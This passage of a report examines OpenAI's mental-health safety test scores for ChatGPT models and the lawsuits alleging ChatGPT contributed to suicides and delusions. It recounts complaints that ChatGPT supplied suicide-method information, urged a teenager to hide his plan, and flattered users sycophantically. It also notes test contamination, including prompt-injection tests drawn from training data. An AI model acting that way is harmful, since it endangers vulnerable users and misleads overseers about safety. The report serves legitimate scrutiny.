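Mowshowitz suspected that OpenAI had trained the model specifically to do well on the test, because the jump from 27 to 92 percent was much larger than the improvement clinicians saw. This could have happened without test conversations being in the training data, because the taxonomies shape both training and grading, so the model should do best on the points they cover.

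OpenAI hasn't said whether it kept the mental health test conversations from October 2025 out of training. Outsiders can't check, because it has published neither the conversations nor the full instructions for grading them. OpenAI has been more open about its tests for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), a safety document OpenAI published with the model, discloses that two of these tests came from the same data as the training examples and so can't show how the model would handle new attacks.

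The scores also changed when OpenAI reran the tests. Its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), published sixteen days after the October report, contains new scores for the same two versions of GPT-5.

| Test | August GPT-5, as published in October | August GPT-5, as published in November | October GPT-5, as published in October | October GPT-5, as published in November |
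|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delusions, psychosis and mania | 27.3% | 25.1% | 92.6% | 94.4% |
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 68.8% | 97.6% | 98.6% |
| Self-harm: intent | 87.4% | 89.3% | 93.3% | 89.3% |
| Self-harm: instructions | 80.5% | 85.8% | 89.0% | 94.3% |

The improvement on delusions, psychosis and mania remained. The August model's score on emotional reliance rose by 18 points, which makes the update's improvement there look smaller, and the improvement on self-harm intent disappeared. OpenAI had cautioned that its new tests might change. The October report's figures for suicide and self-harm, 77 and 91 percent, don't match the results of either self-harm test in the table, and OpenAI doesn't explain the difference.

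In the November scores, GPT-5 Thinking, OpenAI's reasoning model at the time, did better than the August default model on both self-harm tests. But it scored only 46.6 percent on delusions, psychosis and mania, about half the retrained default model's score. For those conversations, at least, OpenAI had good reason to end safety routing to reasoning models in October.

OpenAI's clinicians agreed with each other only 71 to 77 percent of the time, which limits what these scores can show. If two clinicians each rated half of the responses as desirable at random, they would agree 50 percent of the time, so the clinicians' actual agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. An automated score of 97 percent therefore means that a model follows OpenAI's rules very closely, not that 97 percent of clinicians would approve of a typical response.

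### Long conversations

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken as a conversation gets longer. This is a serious problem for the program because delusions and emotional reliance tend to build up over many messages, so a test of single replies could miss them.

In October OpenAI reported progress, estimating that its latest models stayed over 95 percent reliable in a set of long conversations that it had based on real situations and chosen for their high likelihood of failure. The accompanying chart showed results for conversations in which the user asks for instructions for suicide or self-harm.

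OpenAI did not define "reliable". If it means that 95 percent of responses are acceptable, and failures are independent, a conversation with 20 risky requests would have about a 64 percent chance of containing at least one bad response. Real failures probably cluster, because a model that has given one bad response may be more likely to give another, so fewer conversations would contain a bad response, but some would contain several. Ordinary long chats should also go better than ones chosen to make the model fail.

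In its early tests of this kind, OpenAI gave the model an existing conversation, often one that already contained bad replies from older models, and graded only the model's next response. In early 2026, before it released GPT-5.3 Instant, the company added simulated users. A program plays a person in distress and reacts to the model's replies, so each conversation can develop differently. OpenAI then grades every response from the model.

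The table shows the share of acceptable responses from the models most people use in ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's August 2026 system card, *GPT-5.6*.

| Model | Delusions, psychosis and mania | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 98.4% | 98.7% | 81.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 99.6% | 96.5% | 83.9% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 98.1% | 98.8% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 99.1% | 98.9% | 96.7% |
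| GPT-5.6 Sol, August (paid plans) | 98.1% | 96.1% | 90.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August (mainly free users) | 97.7% | 96.5% | 91.1% |

Self-harm was ChatGPT's weakest area for most of the year. Its responses improved sharply in June but got worse in August, when the share of unacceptable responses from the main paid model rose from 3.3 to 9.9 percent. OpenAI acknowledged that this increase was statistically significant but released the model anyway, because it had seen no increase in undesired responses when it tested the model on live traffic.

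That decision somewhat resembles the one in April 2025, when OpenAI trusted a live test over its testers' unease. The 2026 live test was a better test for this purpose because it tracked harmful responses and not just whether people liked the model. But OpenAI had warned in November 2025 that live tests before a launch are small and that undesired responses are very rare, which leaves wide margins of error. A live test that finds no increase in such responses is therefore weak evidence that there was none. OpenAI promised to keep monitoring the model and to investigate why the two kinds of test disagreed.

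OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports that the company's next major model improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all three kinds of simulated conversation. It also reports gains on all six of the tests for users under 18 that OpenAI had introduced a month earlier. In those tests, earlier models had been particularly weak on eating disorders. GPT-5.5 Instant passed 63.5 percent of the hard cases after its June update, and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 80.8 percent.

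### Estimates for ordinary conversations

Scores on hard cases don't measure how often ChatGPT responds badly in everyday use. In 2026 OpenAI began estimating that rate before releasing a model. It takes recent conversations with identifying details removed, has the new model rewrite the last response in each, and uses automated labels to count the responses that break its policies.

OpenAI estimated that out of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 Thinking responses, about 3 would break its mental health policy, about 3 its self-harm policy and about 10 its emotional reliance policy. The estimates do not account for ChatGPT's other safeguards, so OpenAI expected the real rates to be lower.

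Four months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) predicted that disallowed mental health responses would fall by roughly 40 percent, from 0.03 to 0.02 percent. The lower figure is still about 20 in 100,000, or seven times the estimate for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI had changed its method considerably, and the later estimate used conversations with a different model, so the difference doesn't mean that the models got worse.

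The new estimate is also hard to reconcile with the one from 2025. In 2025, OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in only 0.01 percent of messages, but in 2026 it expected twice that share of responses to break its mental health policy. The policy also covers isolated delusions, which may explain some of the difference. Changes like these make it very difficult to track the problem over time, and none of the 2026 estimates measures how many people are affected.

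### Independent tests

The largest outside test comes from the research organization Transluce, which published its results on August 31, 2026. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania and 77 variants of AI models released between May 2024 and July 2026. Transluce found that newer models respond much better to people in obvious crisis but sometimes still respond poorly when the signs are less clear, as in creative writing or roleplay about suicide.

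This supports OpenAI's claim of progress, at least for obvious emergencies. Transluce ran the evaluation but depended on cooperation from AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic gave it anonymized information about how real people use their chatbots for mental health support, which made the simulations more realistic. Both companies and Google DeepMind also gave it special access to study how their consumer apps differ from the versions that outside evaluators usually test. The evaluation did not focus on emotional reliance, for which the evidence of improvement still comes mostly from OpenAI.

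A less favorable result appeared in October 2026. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) described research showing that chatbots are good at spotting distress but often fail to refer users to help. *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions* (Voss, 2026), apparently about the same study, attributes it to Scale AI and its DistressBench test. In 35 percent of the test conversations, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google recognized the crisis but did not point the user to a resource such as a suicide hotline. The problem was worst in conversations with several exchanges, where the models tended to offer sympathy instead. The 35 percent covers all three companies, so ChatGPT's own rate could be higher or lower.

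This finding is compatible with OpenAI's high scores because the tests measure different things. OpenAI's automated tests check only for disallowed content, so a kind reply that never mentions a hotline might pass them and fail DistressBench, even though OpenAI says it trains its models to direct people to crisis lines. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, objected more broadly in *GPT 5.5* (2026) that OpenAI's scores reflect only whether the model broke a policy, when he cares most about whether the response helps or harms the user.

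OpenAI has since made some progress toward measuring that. On September 23, OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presented a benchmark developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. It covers everyday stress and difficult relationships as well as emergencies, and assesses whether responses are helpful as well as safe. OpenAI made the benchmark open, so outsiders can examine it in a way they could not examine the October 2025 tests. Two weeks later, OpenAI's system card *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) included it alongside the simulated conversations.

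## The lawsuits and OpenAI's defense

Families and users began suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on mental health in August 2025, and state governments followed in 2026. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether OpenAI is liable in any of these cases. Most of what the public knows about the users involved comes from the plaintiffs' complaints or OpenAI's replies, and each side chooses what to quote.

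### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco on August 26, 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide on April 11. According to the *First Amended Complaint*, written by the family's law firm, Edelson, Adam began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024, and by late fall he was confiding in it about his anxiety and his sense that life was meaningless.

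The Raines allege that ChatGPT became Adam's closest confidant and drew him away from his family. They say it began giving him information about suicide methods in January 2025. When he uploaded photographs of injuries from earlier attempts, it identified a medical emergency but continued the conversation. When he wrote that he wanted someone to find signs of his plan and stop him, it urged him to keep them hidden. They allege that it also offered to draft a suicide note and, on his last night, gave him practical feedback on his preparations.

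According to the Raines, OpenAI's systems tracked Adam's decline but never stopped a conversation, although ChatGPT routinely refuses requests for the text of copyrighted books. The family wants damages and changes to the product, including mandatory age verification, parental consent for minors, and an automatic end to any conversation about methods of suicide or self-harm (Los Angeles Times, 2025).

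The Raines make seven legal claims. Four are for defective design and failure to warn, each brought under both strict product liability and negligence. The fifth is for unfair business practices. The last two are a wrongful-death claim for the family's own loss and a "survival" action for claims Adam could have brought had he lived.

### The dispute over the Model Spec

In October 2025 the Raines amended their complaint to argue that OpenAI had deliberately weakened its rules on suicide. They cite three documents:

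- **July 2022:** OpenAI's guidelines told ChatGPT to refuse certain kinds of content, including content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm.
- **May 8, 2024:** Five days before GPT-4o launched, the first Model Spec told the model to let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support and offer crisis resources. It added that the model should not "change or quit the conversation".
- **February 12, 2025:** A revision kept that rule. It dealt with self-harm under "Take extra care in risky situations" instead of listing it as disallowed content.

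The family's lawyers wrote in a press summary, *News Alert* (2025), that this history changes their theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct. Strict product liability does not depend on intent, but in California, proof that a company consciously disregarded people's safety can support punitive damages.

The documents are real, but the Raines read them very broadly. The family treats the 2022 rule as a ban on any discussion of suicide, yet its wording doesn't clearly cover a teenager who admits to feeling suicidal. TIME noted that the May 2024 guidance also told the model not to encourage self-harm. The Raines acknowledge in their amended complaint that the February 2025 version did too, although their lawyers describe that prohibition as downgraded in their press summary.

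A model can follow both rules by refusing to discuss methods while continuing to talk to the user. If ChatGPT gave Adam the replies his parents describe, it broke OpenAI's written rules. That makes it harder to blame the rules, but a product that breaks its maker's safety rules may still be defective.

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI admitted that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. That makes the rule against quitting look riskier, because a model that must keep talking is more likely to reach the point where its safeguards work worst.

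The lawyers also say Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to 300 a day in April, while the share containing self-harm language rose from 1.6 to 17 percent. They attribute the increase to the February revision. But by their own account, ChatGPT was already discussing methods in January, and a worsening crisis could have raised both numbers without any change to the model.

### OpenAI's answer

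OpenAI first offered its sympathies and said it was reviewing the case, according to Fortune (2025). In its formal answer that November, the company denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It argued that he had misused the product, because its terms barred minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and anyone from using it for self-harm. OpenAI also told the court that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used ChatGPT and that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

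OpenAI said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the Raines had quoted selected parts of the chats that needed more context. It gave the court the transcripts under seal. By December 17 the family had chosen to keep only a portion of them sealed.

The two accounts partly overlap. The amended complaint quotes Adam as saying he had been suicidal since he was about 11, and it acknowledges that ChatGPT sometimes expressed concern. ChatGPT could have recommended help 100 times and also given the harmful replies. If so, the dispute is about how much those replies contributed to his death.

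### The seven suits of November 2025

On November 6, 2025, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven more suits in California. Their summary of the cases accompanies the San Francisco Superior Court's order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

| User | Age | Alleged harm |
|---|---|---|
| Amaurie Lacey | 17 | Death by suicide |
| Zane Shamblin | 23 | Death by suicide |
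| Joshua Enneking | 26 | Death by suicide |
| Joe Ceccanti | 48 | Death by suicide |
| Jacob Irwin | 30 | Delusions and suicidal thoughts |
| Hannah Madden | 32 | Delusions and suicidal thoughts |
| Allan Brooks | 48 | Delusions |

The lawyers allege that the four people who died had also developed delusions. In those cases, they also claim that OpenAI broke California's law against aiding suicide and, in Shamblin's case, its manslaughter law. These are civil claims, not criminal charges.

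Fortune (2025) reported that all seven plaintiffs claim OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative. The Raines make a similar but more detailed claim, alleging that Altman moved the launch to May 13, 2024, a day before a Google event, and that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week.

To connect an early launch to harm a year later, the plaintiffs would need to show that more testing would have revealed the danger and led OpenAI to fix it. More weeks of the same tests might have found nothing, because OpenAI's release tests still didn't track sycophancy in April 2025. But the plaintiffs could argue that failing to test for sycophancy was itself negligent.

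OpenAI released the sycophantic update of April 2025 about two weeks after Adam died, so the update cannot have contributed to his death. His parents nevertheless cite the company's admission that the update made GPT-4o's replies "overly supportive but disingenuous". The update was available only briefly, so other plaintiffs who allege months of harm also need evidence about other versions of GPT-4o.

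### The coordinated proceeding and the filings of 2026

On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted the plaintiffs' request to coordinate the seven suits with Raine and four others, as Proceeding No. 5431. OpenAI supported the request, while the Raines and another plaintiff, First County Bank, opposed it. Coordination lets one judge manage evidence and pretrial disputes for all the cases, which can still go to trial separately. The order paused most activity until the new judge was in place. It didn't address whether any of the claims were true.

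The plaintiffs' lawyers expected to question at least 20 company employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses. Later that month, OpenAI asked the public to reserve judgment, since initial filings often leave out important circumstances.

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman, and then himself. Her heirs allege that ChatGPT intensified his delusions (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025, *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’*). First County Bank represents her estate. Soelberg's estate filed its own suit in federal court, and OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss or pause it because of the Adams case in state court.

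On April 13, 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to halt the federal case, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He reasoned that the state case might not settle everything, the Daily Journal reported. A failure-to-warn claim depends on which risks a company knew about, and OpenAI may have known different things about self-harm and harm to others. The ruling did not decide who was right.

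By June, OpenAI faced 18 coordinated suits over suicides and suicide attempts, according to lawyers cited in The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026). The mother, Kristie Carrier, alleges that her daughter Alice, 24, told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts more than a dozen times without triggering human review. Carrier says ChatGPT suggested crisis hotlines but agreed when Alice called them unhelpful. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said the version Alice used was no longer available.

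Four more suits followed on October 14. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) say he had no history of mental health problems, and that ChatGPT convinced him through philosophical conversations that life was suffering. If that is right, OpenAI can't point to an earlier illness as it does in Raine. But a philosophical discussion is much harder to identify as dangerous than a request for information about methods. In two of the other suits, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works allege that ChatGPT caused them to develop psychosis, from which they are recovering.

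The coordinated cases do not appear to have produced a verdict or settlement, and no trial date appears to be public. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (December 1, 2026) describes the families as still learning whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible.

### What the plaintiffs must prove

The main private claims depend on four issues. OpenAI's defenses in the table come from its filings and public statements.

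| Issue | What plaintiffs must show | OpenAI's defense |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design | ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or its design's risks outweighed its benefits | ChatGPT is a "software-based service", and OpenAI trains it to direct people in distress to help |
| Failure to warn | OpenAI knew, or could have known, of a risk that users would not recognize, and did not warn them adequately | The terms of use restrict use by minors and forbid use for self-harm |
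| Negligence | A reasonably careful company would have acted differently | OpenAI works with mental health experts and keeps improving its safeguards |
| Causation | ChatGPT was a substantial factor in the harm | Earlier illness, life circumstances or misuse explain the harm |

OpenAI calls ChatGPT a service because strict product liability applies only to products. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) explains that courts have split over whether social media platforms are products. In Garcia v. Character Technologies, a suit over a teenager's suicide after he used another company's chatbot, a federal judge in Florida treated the chatbot as a product because the claims concerned specific design features. The judge was also not prepared to hold that a chatbot's output is speech protected by the First Amendment. The ruling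 came early in the case and does not bind California's courts, but it is a useful precedent for the plaintiffs.

AI companies may also invoke Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for publishing other people's content. The law applies less clearly to ChatGPT than to a social network because ChatGPT generates its own replies. The plaintiffs can also partly avoid the issue by focusing on features such as memory and sycophancy.

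California law gives the plaintiffs an important advantage on design. If they show that a design caused an injury, the manufacturer must prove that its benefits outweigh its risks. OpenAI could point to the many people who use ChatGPT safely, including those it directs to help. The plaintiffs could answer that a safer design would have kept those benefits. Resolving this dispute may take a lot of expert evidence, because developers don't program a language model's individual replies and often can't explain why it gave a particular one.

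Misuse is a weak defense if OpenAI could foresee it. The company's written rules have covered conversations about suicide since at least 2024, so it expected some users to discuss suicide with ChatGPT. In a case involving a mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument is harder to make when a user has repeatedly told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts.

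Causation may be the hardest thing for the plaintiffs to prove. Many people become suicidal or delusional without using a chatbot, and a transcript can't show what would have happened without one. But the plaintiffs don't have to prove that ChatGPT was the only cause. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT drove him deeper into delusions he already had. OpenAI could blame his illness for the harm, but ChatGPT could still have made it worse.

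### The 2025 safeguards as evidence

OpenAI can present the changes it made in 2025 as proof that it took the problem seriously. It announced some of them before the first suit, which undercuts the Raines' claim that OpenAI acknowledged no safety problems until they sued.

The Raines call the later measures cosmetic. They argue that parental controls depend on parents finding them and that minors can still open accounts without consent. They also say the controls don't alert parents when a child discusses self-harm, which conflicts with OpenAI's description of its alerts to linked parents.

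The same changes can help the plaintiffs, who can ask why OpenAI had not sharply reduced undesired responses about suicide in April if it could do so in October. California generally bars the use of later safety improvements to prove negligence, but its supreme court decided in 1974 that this bar does not apply to strict product liability. The plaintiffs may therefore be able to cite the October update as evidence that a safer design was possible. OpenAI could reply that the update relied on newer models and methods that it didn't have in April.

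A later suit, Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), includes a claim of "negligent undertaking", which generally applies to someone who takes on the job of protecting others and does it carelessly. On that theory, OpenAI's voluntary safeguards could themselves become grounds for a suit if they fail.

The published figures can also help either side. OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning makes it hard to call such conversations unforeseeable. But the company published it in October 2025, after the deaths in the first suits, so it doesn't prove what OpenAI knew at the time, though internal documents could.

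The Raines also cite Altman's remark that about 1,500 people a week probably discuss suicide with ChatGPT and still die by suicide. Altman estimated this figure by applying ChatGPT's approximate share of the world's population to the number of suicides worldwide. The estimate does not show whether ChatGPT contributed to any of the deaths.

The Raines cite more specific evidence from test results that OpenAI published with GPT-5 in August 2025. GPT-4o scored 100 percent on single prompts asking for self-harm instructions but 73.5 percent in conversations with several exchanges. The tests used different material, so length alone may not explain the gap. Still, the result supports the Raines' argument that testing single prompts missed a danger in how people actually used ChatGPT. The plaintiffs would also need to show that OpenAI knew this, or should have known it, before Adam died.

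### Government action

The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, opened an inquiry in September 2025. It ordered OpenAI and six other companies to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions, particularly for harm to children and teenagers. The agency used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing any company of breaking the law.

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. It accused the company of giving information to school shooters, offering guidance on self-harm and addicting young users. *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) reports that a federal judge returned the case to state court in September. The ruling did not resolve Florida's claims.

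On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main charge is that the company misled the public, particularly parents, about safety. The states allege that OpenAI promised a safe product while ChatGPT encouraged delusions, assisted with suicide and gave dangerous medical advice. They say that the app's age ratings of 12+ and 13+ gave false reassurance and that some guardrails are easy to get around. They also accuse the company of using sycophancy to build dependency and of collecting children's data without proper consent.

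The states' theory avoids some of the difficulties of the private suits. A state has to show that OpenAI's statements to consumers were misleading, but it generally doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death. OpenAI could answer by pointing to what it published in 2025 about long conversations and users in distress. The states could reply that a parent choosing an app is much more likely to see its age rating than a technical post about its failures.

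OpenAI does not appear to have published a detailed response to the eight suits. In the private cases, it has consistently expressed sympathy, pointed to its work with clinicians and asked people to wait for the evidence.
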